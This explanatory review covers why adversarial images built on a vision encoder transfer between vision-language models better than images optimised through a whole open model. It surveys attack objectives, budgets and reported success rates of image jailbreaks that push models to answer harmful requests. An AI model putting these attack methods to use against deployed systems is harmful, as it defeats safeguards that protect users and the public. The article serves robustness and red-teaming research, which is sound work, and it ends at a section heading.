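# Why adversarial images made on a vision encoder transfer better than images made through a whole open vision-language model

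## How an image attack is carried from one model to another

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong or unwanted answer about it. Image classifiers are vulnerable to these images, and so are vision-language models (VLMs), which take an image and text and answer in text. This vulnerability matters more as people put VLMs to serious use. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reported a 61% success rate at making the commercial model GPT-4.1 give a wrong diagnosis on a sample of 100 chest X-rays.

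Attackers rarely have access to the weights of a commercial model such as GPT-4.1, so they usually build the image on an open model and then submit it to the closed one. The open model is called the surrogate, and the closed one is called the victim model. The attack transfers if an image optimised on the surrogate also works on the victim.

The attacker has to choose a surrogate, either a vision encoder alone, which is the part of a VLM that turns an image into vectors, or a complete open VLM. The complete VLM seems to be the closer copy of the victim. The path an image takes through a VLM, from pixels to answer, helps explain why the choice matters.

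### From pixels to answer

Many open VLMs consist of three networks in a row: a pretrained image encoder, a small learned network that connects it to the language model, here called the projector, and the pretrained language model itself. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) calls this the "adapter" style. A common example is LLaVA-1.5, an open model that Liu, Li and colleagues built from public parts and public data (*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023).

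The encoder in LLaVA-1.5 is a version of CLIP, a network trained on pairs of images and captions so that matching pairs produce similar vectors. It divides a 336 × 336 pixel image into a 24 × 24 grid of 576 square patches, each 14 pixels wide. Its transformer layers let each patch draw on information from all the others. For each patch, the encoder produces a vector of 1,024 numbers, called a patch token. It also produces a class token, a vector that summarises the whole image and is useful for classification.

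LLaVA-1.5 does not use that summary. By default, it takes the patch tokens from the encoder's second-to-last layer, according to Hugging Face's model page, *LLaVa*. The same default setting drops the class token, according to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* for the successor model, LLaVA-NeXT.

Next comes the projector, which maps each patch token into the space where the language model keeps its word vectors. In LLaVA-1.5 it has two layers. *ReVA* (2026), which describes a different VLM with the same type of projector, gives the formula for a single patch token $z_i$:

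$$m_i = W_2\,\mathrm{GELU}(W_1 z_i + b_1) + b_2$$

Here $W_1$, $W_2$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are learned weights and GELU is a smooth non-linear function. The projector applies the same weights to each of the 576 patch vectors, changing their width but not their number. In the smaller LLaVA-1.5, whose language model is Vicuna-7B, the width grows from 1,024 to 4,096. *Inverse-LLaVA* (2025) gives these figures for this pair of vision encoder and language model. For the larger LLaVA-1.5, *X-LLaVA* (Shin, Lim and colleagues, 2024) gives an output width of 5,120.

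The language model receives the 576 projected vectors together with the vectors of the user's prompt, and generates its answer one token at a time. It holds more than 95% of the 7B model's parameters, according to Neo and colleagues.

How such models are trained also matters for attacks. Shin and colleagues follow LLaVA's two-stage recipe, training only the projector in the first stage and the projector together with the language model in the second. Neither stage changes the encoder, so the finished VLM contains an encoder that anybody can download separately.

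Other VLMs have the same three parts but use different versions of them. *Attention-space Contrastive Guidance for Efficient Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (2026) lists some of the differences. MiniGPT-4 has an encoder from the EVA-CLIP family and a connector that compresses the image into 32 vectors. Qwen-VL-Chat uses an OpenCLIP encoder and passes 256 vectors to its language model. When an adversarial image made on LLaVA-1.5 is given to either model, the encoder, the connector and the language model's training all differ.

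### The budget and the search

An attacker who could repaint the whole picture could easily change the model's answer, so studies set a perturbation budget, the largest change allowed to any pixel. If $\delta$ is the change made to the clean image $x$, the constraint is $\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$. A budget of 8/255 lets each colour value move by at most 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, or about 3% of the range. Zhang and colleagues use 8/255, while *VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses smaller budgets of 2/255 and 4/255.

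The same stated budget can allow different changes to an image. A budget of 8/255 ordinarily limits the change to each pixel, but the method that Zhang and colleagues propose treats it as the average over all pixels. The method allows more change in the regions that best match a caption of the image and less elsewhere, so some pixels can change by more than 8/255.

Most attackers search for a change within the budget using projected gradient descent (PGD), for which the usual reference is *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). The attacker picks a quantity to increase, such as the model's error, and computes its gradient with respect to the pixels, which gives the effect of a small change in each pixel. The attacker then moves every pixel a small step in the direction that increases this quantity, cuts back any change that exceeds the budget, and repeats.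 Computing the gradient requires the model's weights, so an attacker who doesn't have the target's weights needs a surrogate.

### Two objectives and their gradients

Encoder-only and end-to-end attacks can share this search and the same budget. They differ in the number they push up. Write $f$ for the encoder, $M$ for the projector, $t$ for the prompt and $y$ for the correct answer. Then, for an attack that only has to make the answer wrong:

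$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{encoder-only:}\quad & \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\; d\big(f(x+\delta),\, f(x)\big)\\[4pt]
\text{end-to-end:}\quad & \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\; -\log p\big(y \mid M(f(x+\delta)),\, t\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

The encoder-only attack maximises a distance $d$ between the features of the altered image and those of the clean one. A common choice for $d$ is one minus the cosine similarity, which depends on the direction of the feature vectors but not their length. The end-to-end attack minimises the probability that the whole VLM gives the correct answer to a prompt. The encoder-only attack needs no prompt or answer, so an attacker can use the same altered image for captioning, question answering or any other task.

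The chain rule shows what else separates them. Let $z = f(x+\delta)$ be the encoder's features, $m = M(z)$ the projected vectors, and $\ell$ the end-to-end loss. Let $J_f$ and $J_M$ be the Jacobians of encoder and projector, that is, the matrices that record how each output responds to a small change in each input. Then

$$
\nabla_\delta\, d = J_f^{\top}\,\nabla_z d,
\qquad
\nabla_\delta\, \ell = J_f^{\top}\; J_M^{\top}\;\nabla_m \ell .
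$$

Both gradients end in the same factor $J_f^{\top}$, which converts a desired change in features into a change in pixels. In the encoder-only attack, the desired change is to move the features away from their original values. In the end-to-end attack, it is the product of two further factors. The first is $J_M^{\top}$, which for a single patch equals $W_1^{\top}\,\mathrm{diag}\big(\mathrm{GELU}'(W_1 z_i + b_1)\big)\,W_2^{\top}$ and so depends on the weights of this particular projector. The second is $\nabla_m \ell$, which the attacker computes by backpropagating through every layer of the language model (*From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) counts 32 in Vicuna-7B), so it depends on that model's weights, the prompt and the answer.

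On the surrogate, the extra factors help by directing the search towards feature changes that affect the answer, whereas an encoder-only search may use its budget on changes that the language model ignores. A victim with a different projector and language model has different values for these factors, so the surrogate's values may be a poor guide. The algebra does not show how poor, because the two language models might respond to image features in much the same way. In that case, the extra factors would carry over and do no harm.

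Mei and colleagues found some evidence that the text-dependent part matters even when the model stays the same. At a budget of 4/255, they tested images from an end-to-end captioning attack on question answering, and vice versa. Performance did not fall much in either direction. This result is suggestive at most, because a black-box attack using stand-in encoders also had little effect across the two tasks, and the small budget may explain part of both failures.

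Encoder-only attacks also differ from one another, mainly in the features they target. Some compare class tokens. LLaVA-1.5 discards the class token, so such an attack affects its answer only by also shifting the patch tokens. Mei and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, the shift in the patch tokens is at most about $3/\sqrt{n}$ times the shift in the class token, where $n$ is the number of patches. That is a little under a fifth for the 256 patches in their example, and by the same formula an eighth for the 576 patches of LLaVA-1.5. They therefore apply the loss directly to the patch tokens. Comparisons between encoder-only and end-to-end attacks thus depend on whether a study picked a weak or a strong encoder-only attack.

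### Three goals and several yardsticks

The objectives above are for untargeted attacks, which succeed whenever the model's answer is wrong. A targeted attack must make the model report content the attacker chose in advance, such as an object that is not in the picture. An image jailbreak must make the model comply with requests it should refuse.

These goals differ in difficulty. An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any of the many possible wrong captions, while a targeted attack has to bring the victim model's features or output close to one particular meaning. A jailbreak aims to change how the model behaves rather than what it reports about the picture, so there is no obvious picture for the altered image to imitate. End-to-end attackers can deal with this fairly easily by putting the wanted reply into the loss, but encoder-only attackers first have to find an image or text whose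 features will produce the wanted behavior.

A targeted encoder-only attack moves an image's features towards a chosen target, rather than just away from those of the original image. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Pang and colleagues, 2023) compares two versions on surrogates such as CLIP. One pulls the altered image's features towards those of the target text, and the other pulls them towards those of an image generated from that text. On one CLIP surrogate, the generated images had an average similarity of 0.313 to their target texts. Altered images reached 0.302 when matched to the generated images and 0.570 when matched directly to the text. An altered photograph that scores much higher than an actual depiction of the text has probably exploited a peculiarity of that one encoder, so a high score on the surrogate doesn't guarantee that the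 attack will transfer.

Studies differ in how they measure success, just as they differ in their goals. The most common measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacked images that meet the study's criterion for success. For classification and question answering, Zhang and colleagues count how often a correct answer becomes incorrect. An image has no single correct caption, so for captioning they have another VLM judge whether the attack worked. Mei and colleagues report the percentage by which a standard score falls, and Zhao and colleagues measure how close the victim model's reply is to the target text.

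How strong an attack looks can depend heavily on the metric. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, an earlier encoder-only method called VT-Attack reached an ASR of 46.0% on LLaVA-1.5. On the same images, the average similarity between the caption and the clean picture, as measured by one CLIP model, fell only from 0.264 to 0.246. It is even harder to compare an untargeted ASR for an encoder-only attack with a jailbreak ASR for an end-to-end attack, because the two attacks differ in both goal and surrogate.

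### What has to happen inside the victim

Zhang and colleagues state two conditions that an encoder-only attack must meet in order to transfer. They call one cross-encoder transferability: the perturbation, made on the surrogate encoder, must also change the features of the victim's encoder, even if the two encoders differ in patch size or training data. The other is encoder-to-model transferability: the changed features must pass through the victim's projector and language model and alter the output. With $f^V$, $M^V$ and $L^V$ for the victim's encoder, projector and language model, the attack transfers when

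$$L^V\big(M^V(f^V(x+\delta)),\,t\big) \ne y .$$

Some experiments test only encoder-to-model transfer. Mei and colleagues optimise their images on CLIP ViT-L/14, the type of encoder that LLaVA-1.5 contains, so the attack hardly needs to transfer between encoders. They call this a grey-box setting because the attacker knows one part of the victim. They report that performance fell by as much as 94.5% on captioning and 75.7% on question answering, at budgets no larger than 4/255. Large changes in the features evidently reach the model's output, even though the attacker never used its projector or language model.

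They also offer a proof for the step from the encoder's features to the language model's input. If the projector is a single matrix $W$ whose smallest singular value $\sigma_{\min}$ is above zero, then a feature change of size $\Delta$ produces a change of at least $\sigma_{\min}\Delta$ at the language model's input, so the projector cannot erase it. The original LLaVA has a linear projector of this kind. The proof does not cover LLaVA-1.5, whose projector has two layers with a non-linear function between them, and a connector that compresses an image into 32 vectors is even further from its assumptions. The proof also does not cover what happens inside the language model, which may receive altered vectors and still give the right answer.

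Whether an attack changes the model's description depends partly on where in the picture the change falls. When Neo and colleagues blanked out the image tokens at and right around an object in LLaVA-1.5, about 33 of the 576 on average, the model stopped mentioning the object in 72% of the descriptions that had named it before. Information about an object is largely in the tokens at its own position, so an attack that disturbs mainly the background can change the features a lot without changing the description.

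Zhang and colleagues looked for this kind of mismatch by comparing attention maps, which show the patches that a network weights most heavily. They took the top fifth of patches from each of two maps and divided the number in both sets by the number in at least one. The overlap was 0.156 between CLIP ViT-L/14 and another encoder, SigLIP, but 0.112 between CLIP ViT-L/14 and LLaVA. Two random selections of a fifth would overlap at about 0.111, so the encoder's top patches were almost useless for predicting which ones LLaVA weighted most while generating text, even though LLaVA's own encoder is of the same type. Attention is only a rough guide to what drives an answer, and an attack that disturbs all patches need not depend on which ones get the most attention. Still, the result supports treating transfer from an encoder to a full model as a separate problem.

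Success rates drop when the encoders differ as well. VT-Attack images made on CLIP ViT-L/14 succeeded 46.0% of the time on LLaVA-1.5, but 31.4% on Qwen2.5-VL and 31.6% on InternVL3, two newer open models. The change of encoder is a likely cause, but these models also differ from LLaVA-1.5 in projector, language model and training data, so the drop cannot be attributed to any one of these differences.

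Images optimised through whole open VLMs, jailbreaks above all, have mostly failed on other models, which makes a whole VLM a worse surrogate than an encoder alone. This is surprising because a whole VLM resembles the victim more completely and would be expected to work better. Its gradient passes through an encoder, a projector and a language model, much as the image will in the victim, so the search can favour feature changes that still affect the answer. An encoder-only attack does not optimise for what happens after the encoder.

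## Images optimised through whole open models rarely work on others

In 2023, early tests of whether end-to-end images transfer used two or three models each. Most of the larger tests that followed in 2024 also found little or no transfer.

### Early tests on a few models

Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Image Hijacks*, optimised images that make a VLM reply with one fixed sentence, whatever the user asks. On LLaVA-13B, the model used to make them, the images worked 99% of the time at a perturbation budget of 8/255. Images made on LLaVA had a 0% success rate on BLIP-2, another open model, and so did images made on BLIP-2 when tested on LLaVA. An image optimised jointly on LLaVA and a third model, InstructBLIP, succeeded 99.8% of the time on LLaVA and 80.6% on InstructBLIP, but still 0% on BLIP-2.

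Only an exact match with the fixed sentence counted as a success, so an image could make the sentence more likely and still score zero. This happened on BLIP-2, where the loss fell from about 5 to between 3 and 4 while the joint image was being optimised on the other two models.

The unusual goal may also have contributed to these zeros, so they can't be attributed to the choice of surrogate alone. The encoder-based attacks of Zhao and colleagues change what a picture appears to show, whereas a hijack has to give the model an instruction. Bailey and colleagues informally tried to give an image the same embedding as a written prompt, but they could not get close enough to affect the model's behaviour. They therefore had no working encoder-only attack to compare with the end-to-end one for this goal.

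Qi, Huang and colleagues (2023) used a measure that was easier to meet in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*. They optimised images to make a small set of derogatory sentences more likely, then counted how often a VLM gave toxic continuations of a text prompt. Across three models, the images raised the share of toxic continuations by 27.1 to 43.1 percentage points on the model they were optimised on and by 8.7 to 23.3 points on the others.

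These figures show some transfer, but they overstate it. For each pair of models, Qi and colleagues report the strongest of four versions of the image. The two largest gains, 17.6 and 23.3 points, were also between MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, which share a language model (Vicuna) and a type of encoder. When either the surrogate or the victim was LLaVA, which used Llama 2 as its language model in this study, the gain was at most 12.3 points. A toxic continuation also falls short of a jailbreak, since it need not help anyone do harm.

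In *Red Teaming GPT-4V*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2024) tested both teams' methods on actual harmful requests. They made the images on MiniGPT-4, paired them with 1,445 questions and used a safety classifier, Llama Guard, to label the answers. The table gives the percentage of answers labelled harmful.

| Model | No attack | Image optimised for toxic text | Image optimised for compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
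| MiniGPT-4 (surrogate) | 9.7 | 34.1 | 36.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 17.9 | 15.8 | 17.1 |
| Fuyu | 8.7 | 6.8 | 6.3 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| CogVLM | 7.0 | 9.7 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4V | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The largest gain on any victim was 2.7 points, on CogVLM, and on LLaVA-1.5 and Fuyu the images did slightly worse than no attack. The open victims could still be attacked through the image. Chen and colleagues also tried FigStep, which writes the request into the picture as text and uses no optimisation. It raised the harmful share on all four open victims, to between 14.5% and 34.9%. GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision model at the time, also resisted FigStep almost completely, so its zeros are weak evidence about transfer in particular.

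### The test on more than 40 models

These early studies used too few models to show what a surrogate and a victim must have in common. To find out, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues attacked and tested more than 40 open VLMs in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024, published at ICLR 2025). Most of these models belong to or extend Prismatic, a suite of VLMs that share training code but combine different parts. The team trained 18 new ones by pairing each of six language models with each of three vision backbones: CLIP, SigLIP, and SigLIP combined with DINOv2. Such a suite lets researchers compare models that share an encoder but have different language models, or the reverse.

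The objective is the jailbreak version of the end-to-end attack. Take $N$ pairs of a harmful request $q_n$ and an answer $r_n$ that complies with it, and let $S$ be the set of attacked models. The attacker looks for the one image $x$ that solves

$$
\min_{x}\; -\sum_{v\in S}\,\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p_v\big(r_n \mid q_n,\, x\big).
$$

The sum over $n$ makes the image work for many requests at once, including new ones. The sum over $v$ allows an ensemble of surrogates and has only one term when there is a single surrogate. Schaeffer and colleagues started from random noise or a photograph and set no perturbation budget, so a tight budget cannot explain the results that follow. They used three sets of requests and answers, the largest with 48,000 training pairs on 51 topics, and kept separate pairs for testing.

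They measured success in two ways. The first was the loss on the test pairs, which is easy to compute but misses harmful answers that differ from the expected wording. For the second, they had Claude 3 Opus describe how harmful and how helpful each answer was, then rate it from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful and useful to the person asking). They rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1, so a score of 87.5% means an average rating of about 4.5, not the share of attacks that succeeded. An image that makes a model produce nonsense counts as a failure under this scoring. The team also tried two ready-made safety classifiers but dropped them because their verdicts often differed from its own.

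The attack broke all 30 models that the team attacked individually, each in fewer than 500 steps, whether or not the language model had been through safety training. None of the resulting images transferred to any other model, even when the two models shared an encoder or a language model. The choice of starting image and set of requests made no difference.

The failure between models with the same encoder is the most informative of these. The usual training recipe leaves the encoder unchanged, so if two such models also prepare images in the same way, the image produces identical feature vectors in both. This automatically meets the cross-encoder condition, one of the two that Zhang and colleagues set for transfer. The attack must therefore fail later, in the projector or the language model.

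The language models do share some weaknesses, at least to text. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) describes text jailbreaks that transferred between models when made and tested on 16 Prismatic VLMs without any image. Transfer seemed stronger where the surrogate and the victim had the same language model. This weakens the argument that the models' safety training is too different for any attack to transfer. According to the paper, image jailbreaks transfer less well because images act on a model's internal representations, which differ between models, while text enters through an input that all models share.

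Attacking several models at once is a standard way to improve transfer between image classifiers. Schaeffer and colleagues optimised one image on each of three ensembles of eight VLMs. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its ensemble, on requests it had not been optimised for, but no models outside it. Running the optimisation for much longer did not improve transfer.

Breaking eight models at once took about as many steps as breaking one, and the loss ended at about the same level. If using eight models had forced the search towards a weakness that VLMs share, one would expect it to be harder than finding a weakness in a single model. The team conjectures that an image has so many free pixel values that the search can find a separate way to break each of the eight.

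### Models that differ in one detail

After finding no transfer between ordinary pairs of models, Schaeffer and colleagues looked for pairs so similar that transfer ought to occur. They began with four VLMs that had the same CLIP encoder, Vicuna language model and randomly initialised projector. One was trained on the instruction data of LLaVA-1.5, and the other three on that data plus one or both of two further datasets. An image optimised on the first model raised the harmfulness score on the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the first model itself. The loss on the other three fell only slightly. Extra training data alone was therefore enough to remove much of the effect.

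In the next pair, one model had LLaVA's two-stage training and the other had one-stage training, in which the projector and the language model learn together from the start. An image optimised on the one-stage model did not transfer to the two-stage model at all, although the two models began with identical parts.

The team then optimised an image on a VLM trained for one epoch (one pass through its training data) and tried it on checkpoints of the same VLM after 1.25, 1.5, 2 and 3 epochs. The longer the model had trained beyond the first epoch, the less the image worked. At three epochs the score was about 40%, not far above the roughly 30% without an attack. The further training used no new data and added no new parts to the model. If the encoder stayed fixed here too, the loss of transfer came entirely from changes to the projector and the language model.

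These tests used nine models: the basic one-stage VLM, three with extra data, one with two-stage training and four later checkpoints. In the last experiment, each model was the victim in turn, and the team attacked one, two or all eight of the others. For every victim except the two-stage model, transfer improved as the team attacked more models, and the score came close to the maximum with all eight. Even attacking all eight had no effect on the two-stage model.

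So ensembles can help if their members are close relatives of the victim. The number of relatives also seems to matter. The two-model ensembles used the models nearest to the victim, so going from two to eight meant adding more distant ones, and transfer still improved. This would be difficult to exploit against a commercial model. When the victim was the checkpoint at 1.5 epochs, for example, the ensemble included the same model at 1.25 and 2 epochs, and an outsider would not have such neighbouring checkpoints. Schaeffer and colleagues also have no mathematical definition of "highly similar", so an attacker cannot use their result to determine in advance which surrogates are close enough.

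Changing the data or the length of training left some transfer, but two-stage training left none, which Schaeffer and colleagues attribute to the projector. The first stage trains only the projector, so joint training begins with the same language model as in the one-stage case, but with a trained projector instead of the random one the other models started from. Two-stage training therefore amounts to one-stage training with a different initial projector. The researchers conclude that the way image features enter the language model plays a critical part in transfer.

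This finding is consistent with the end-to-end gradient's dependence on the weights of the surrogate's projector. However, the experiment does not isolate the projector. The language model adapts to its projector during joint training, so the two VLMs end up differing in both. The finding also comes from a single two-stage model. A more direct test would retrain the one-stage model from a new random projector and keep everything else the same.

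### A model without a separate projector

If the projector were the only obstacle, images should transfer better between models without one. Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) attacked such a model, Meta's Chameleon, in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*. Chameleon turns an image into 1,024 discrete tokens, much as a text tokeniser splits a sentence into word pieces. A single network, trained from scratch on both image and text tokens, processes them together.

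The step from continuous vectors to discrete tokens blocks the gradient, so the team trained a small network to approximate that step and sent the gradient through this network, which they call a tokenizer shortcut. One version outputs a probability for each possible token, and another directly outputs the vectors that the language model takes in. Using a single image for many requests, the attack produced harmful answers to up to 72.5% of 80 test prompts on Chameleon-7B, compared with 2.5% without an attack.

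On the larger Chameleon-30B, every image scored 0%. On a version of LLaVA-1.6, the images scored 10.0%, compared with 8.8% without an attack, a difference of one prompt in 80. Text jailbreaks optimised on Chameleon-7B did better, scoring up to 41.3% on LLaVA-1.6 and 6.3% on Chameleon-30B.

Part of this failure arises because some of the images don't work even on the model they were made on when it processes them normally. The 72.5% is for images tested with the shortcut still in place. When Rando and colleagues switched it off on Chameleon-7B, in a test with one image per prompt, the success rate of images made with the direct version of the shortcut fell from 70.0% to 0%. Images made with the token-probability version are better evidence about transfer, since they still succeeded on 47.5% of prompts with the shortcut off. They too scored 0% on Chameleon-30B.

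Chameleon-30B is a hard target for any attack because it refused 98.8% of the prompts to begin with. Each Chameleon model also learns its own vectors for the image tokens, and these partly serve the function of a projector. The result is therefore compatible with the broader idea that transfer depends on how image information enters the language model, but it is evidence against the narrower idea that images fail to transfer only because of the separate projector in models such as LLaVA.

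### Claims that such images do transfer

Niu, Ren and colleagues (2024), however, report "notable model-transferability" in *Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model*. They made images on versions of MiniGPT-4 and tried them on four other open VLMs: MiniGPT-v2, LLaVA, InstructBLIP and mPLUG-Owl2.

Schaeffer and colleagues used one of the same sets of requests as Niu and colleagues but found no such transfer. They are not sure why, but suggest several possible reasons, most of which concern how success was measured. Niu and colleagues counted an answer as a success if it did not begin with one of a list of refusal phrases, so nonsense would count. They also accepted answers that partly described the picture or merely repeated the request. Some of their attacks started from a picture of something harmful, such as a grenade, which makes a description of the picture more likely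 to pass as harmful content.

The study by Niu and colleagues also gives no success rates without the attack. It reports a success rate of about 25% on LLaVA, roughly what Schaeffer and colleagues measured on their own VLMs with ordinary images. Schaeffer and colleagues also tested an example that the study had presented as strong transfer. They gave LLaVA the same request without any image and got an almost identical answer. Many of the differences reported in the study are around 5 percentage points, while Schaeffer and colleagues' scores varied by about 10 points from random sampling alone.

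These objections leave the claim unproven but do not refute it. The reply comes from a team with the opposite result, which reran only one example from the experiment. Two of the four victim models, MiniGPT-v2 and InstructBLIP, are also fairly similar to the surrogate, and the toxicity results of Qi and colleagues suggest that some effect can transfer from MiniGPT-4 to InstructBLIP.

Schaeffer and colleagues "do not claim that transfer attacks against VLMs do not exist", only that serious efforts to find them were largely unsuccessful. They lacked the computing power for more sophisticated attacks and accept that optimising the image differently might have changed the findings considerably. Their experiments show that a plain likelihood attack through a whole VLM transfers badly. They ran no encoder-only attack with the same goal, so their experiments don't show whether an encoder would have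 been a better surrogate for the same jailbreak.

Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) later reported a counterexample in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*. They optimised a single image through one whole model, Qwen2-VL-7B, and tested it on five other open VLMs. Their method, UltraBreak, rewards answers that are close to the target in meaning rather than exact wording, and restricts the patterns the image can contain. The average success rate across the five models was 52.2% on the AdvBench benchmark, compared with 6.0% without an attack, and 71.1% on the SafeBench benchmark, compared with 40.6%.

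Those averages overstate the image's effect, because the attack also rewords the request. Cui and colleagues report results for the text alone on four of the victim models. The table gives the success rates on AdvBench in percent.

| Victim model | No attack | Attack text without the image | Attack text with the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.9 | 10.4 | 71.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.0 | 0.4 | 35.8 |
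| LLaVA-1.6 | 21.4 | 91.2 | 92.9 |
| GLM-4.1V | 2.1 | 2.1 | 30.0 |

On LLaVA-1.6, nearly all of the increase comes from the text. On the other three models, the image adds between 28 and 62 points, far more than any earlier end-to-end image achieved on an unrelated victim. The largest gain is on a model from the surrogate's own family, Qwen, but GLM-4.1V, which also gains, comes from a different developer. The answers also became more specific and convincing. A separate grader that scores these qualities from 0 to 1 gave 0.55 on Qwen-VL-Chat and 0.19 on GLM-4.1V, up from 0.02 on each.

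In the same experiments, an earlier attack called UMK, which optimises an image together with a piece of text, again transferred poorly. It succeeded on 97.8% of SafeBench requests on Qwen2-VL but only 20.0% on the other models, half the rate without any attack. Cui and colleagues also reran the attack of Qi and colleagues, but it succeeded less than 1% of the time even on the surrogate, so its poor results on other models are not evidence about transfer.

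UltraBreak has a smaller advantage against commercial models. Cui and colleagues tested it on GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, after removing the most harmful requests from the test set. Its average success rate was 32.3%, compared with 20.0% without an attack. On GPT-4.1-nano, UMK succeeded almost as often as UltraBreak (37.8% compared with 38.8%). Both attacks change the text as well as the image, and without a text-only test on these three models, the results don't show how much of the gain came from the image.

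## The view that the shared vision encoder carries the transfer

One explanation for these failures is that many VLMs use one of a few public vision encoders but have different projectors and language models. A VLM's output about a picture depends on the features from its encoder, so an image that changes those features should affect every VLM that uses the same encoder. The effect of an end-to-end image also depends on the details of one projector and one language model, which other VLMs do not share.

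### Attacking the part that models share

The argument applies to any system built on a pretrained encoder, with or without a language model. *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, 2023) proposes a way to make a single perturbation that works against every task built on a given encoder. The encoder outputs feature vectors rather than labels, so the attacker has no particular wrong answer to aim for.

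Pulfer et al. (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, illustrate the idea with a picture of a horse and the encoder DINOv2. Disrupting the picture's features made both the classification and the segmentation (the division of the picture into objects) wrong, whereas attacking only the segmentation left the classifier's label, "horse", unchanged. This is only one example, but it fits what the encoder view predicts for VLMs.

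In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) point out that the Qwen models with 3 billion and 72 billion parameters share a vision encoder, which makes up 18% of the smaller model and 0.9% of the larger. An attacker who targets only the encoder avoids computing gradients through the rest of the model. Zini and colleagues argue that the resulting images threaten any system with the same encoder.

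The other half of the argument is that end-to-end attacks overfit. Their loss always includes a prompt and an answer, so the search can settle on changes that work only with that wording. Mittal, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting CroPA*, reran an attack from 2024, CroPA, that tries to prevent this by altering the prompt during the search. If $\delta$ is the change to the image $x$, $\tau$ the change to the prompt $t$, and $y^*$ the text the attacker wants, CroPA solves

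$$
\min_{\delta}\;\max_{\tau}\;\mathcal{L}\big(x+\delta,\; t+\tau,\; y^{*}\big),
$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is low when the model is likely to produce $y^*$. The image thus has to succeed even when the prompt is working against it. Afterwards the attacker discards $\tau$ and keeps only the image.

In the replication, CroPA images transferred better to new prompts than images optimised on one fixed prompt or on several. Adding more fixed prompts did not eliminate the difference. An image optimised through the whole model can therefore fail on a new prompt even when the model stays the same.

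Varying the prompt does not reduce the dependence on one language model, and Mittal and colleagues say that relying on a single model's feedback limits transfer. One of their improvements gives the encoder a larger role. They generate a picture of the target text, move the adversarial image's features towards those of the picture, and start the end-to-end search from the resulting image. They report that this raised the success rate and transferability.

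### From CLIP features to whole VLMs

Zhao and colleagues had used encoders as surrogates for whole VLMs in 2023, in the two versions of a targeted attack described earlier. Let $f$ be the surrogate's image encoder, $g$ its text encoder, $c$ the target text and $h(c)$ a picture generated from that text. In symbols, the two objectives are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{image-to-text:}\quad & \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\; f(x+\delta)^{\top} g(c)\\[4pt]
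\text{image-to-image:}\quad & \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\; f(x+\delta)^{\top} f\big(h(c)\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

Both expressions are cosine similarities when the features are scaled to unit length. Image-to-text matching is more direct because the attacker wants the victim to output that text. But it relies on the surrogate to measure accurately how well a picture fits a sentence. Zhao and colleagues doubted that it could, because earlier research suggested that such models treat a sentence much like an unordered bag of words. Image-to-image matching avoids this problem by comparing one picture with another.

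The adversarial images were made on encoders such as CLIP and BLIP with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and six victim models were then asked what each image showed. The table gives the similarity between each reply and the target text, averaged over five CLIP text encoders. Replies to clean images already score between 0.39 and 0.46, although the target texts are unrelated to the pictures, so only the rise above that level matters.

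| Victim model | Clean image | Image-to-text | Image-to-image | Image-to-image, then queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.450 | 0.483 | 0.755 | 0.846 |
| UniDiffuser | 0.402 | 0.656 | 0.700 | 0.743 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.452 | 0.483 | 0.543 | 0.638 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.417 | 0.443 | 0.522 | 0.614 |
| Img2Prompt | 0.461 | 0.470 | 0.476 | 0.791 |
| LLaVA | 0.388 | 0.397 | 0.400 | 0.542 |

Image-to-image matching did better on all six models, but its effect varied widely. It raised the score by about 0.30 on BLIP and UniDiffuser, by about 0.10 on BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4, and by less than 0.02 on Img2Prompt and LLaVA. BLIP was also among the surrogates, so its large gain may reflect a close match between surrogate and victim. The image-to-text results for BLIP and BLIP-2 are identical on all five text encoders, which suggests a copying error in one row.

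In the CLIP scores quoted earlier, the ranking was reversed on the surrogates themselves. Zhao and colleagues suggest that matching the text directly leads to overfitting. This fits the encoder view, since only the objective that transferred worse depends on the surrogate's text encoder. But their explanation also implies that an attack can overfit without any gradient from a language model that writes answers.

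For the results in the last column, the attacker also queried the victim repeatedly with slightly different versions of the image and adjusted it in the direction that brought the replies closer to the target text. Within the same perturbation budget, the score rose to 0.791 on Img2Prompt and 0.542 on LLaVA. Perturbations that worked on these two models therefore existed, but the attack using only the surrogate's features did not find them. Some of the gain may come from fitting the measure, because the attacker used the queries to raise a text similarity much like the one in the table.

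Zhao and colleagues concluded that transfer depends heavily on how similar the surrogate and the victim are. This claim is weaker than the encoder view because it leaves open which parts have to be similar.

### VEAttack and the patch tokens

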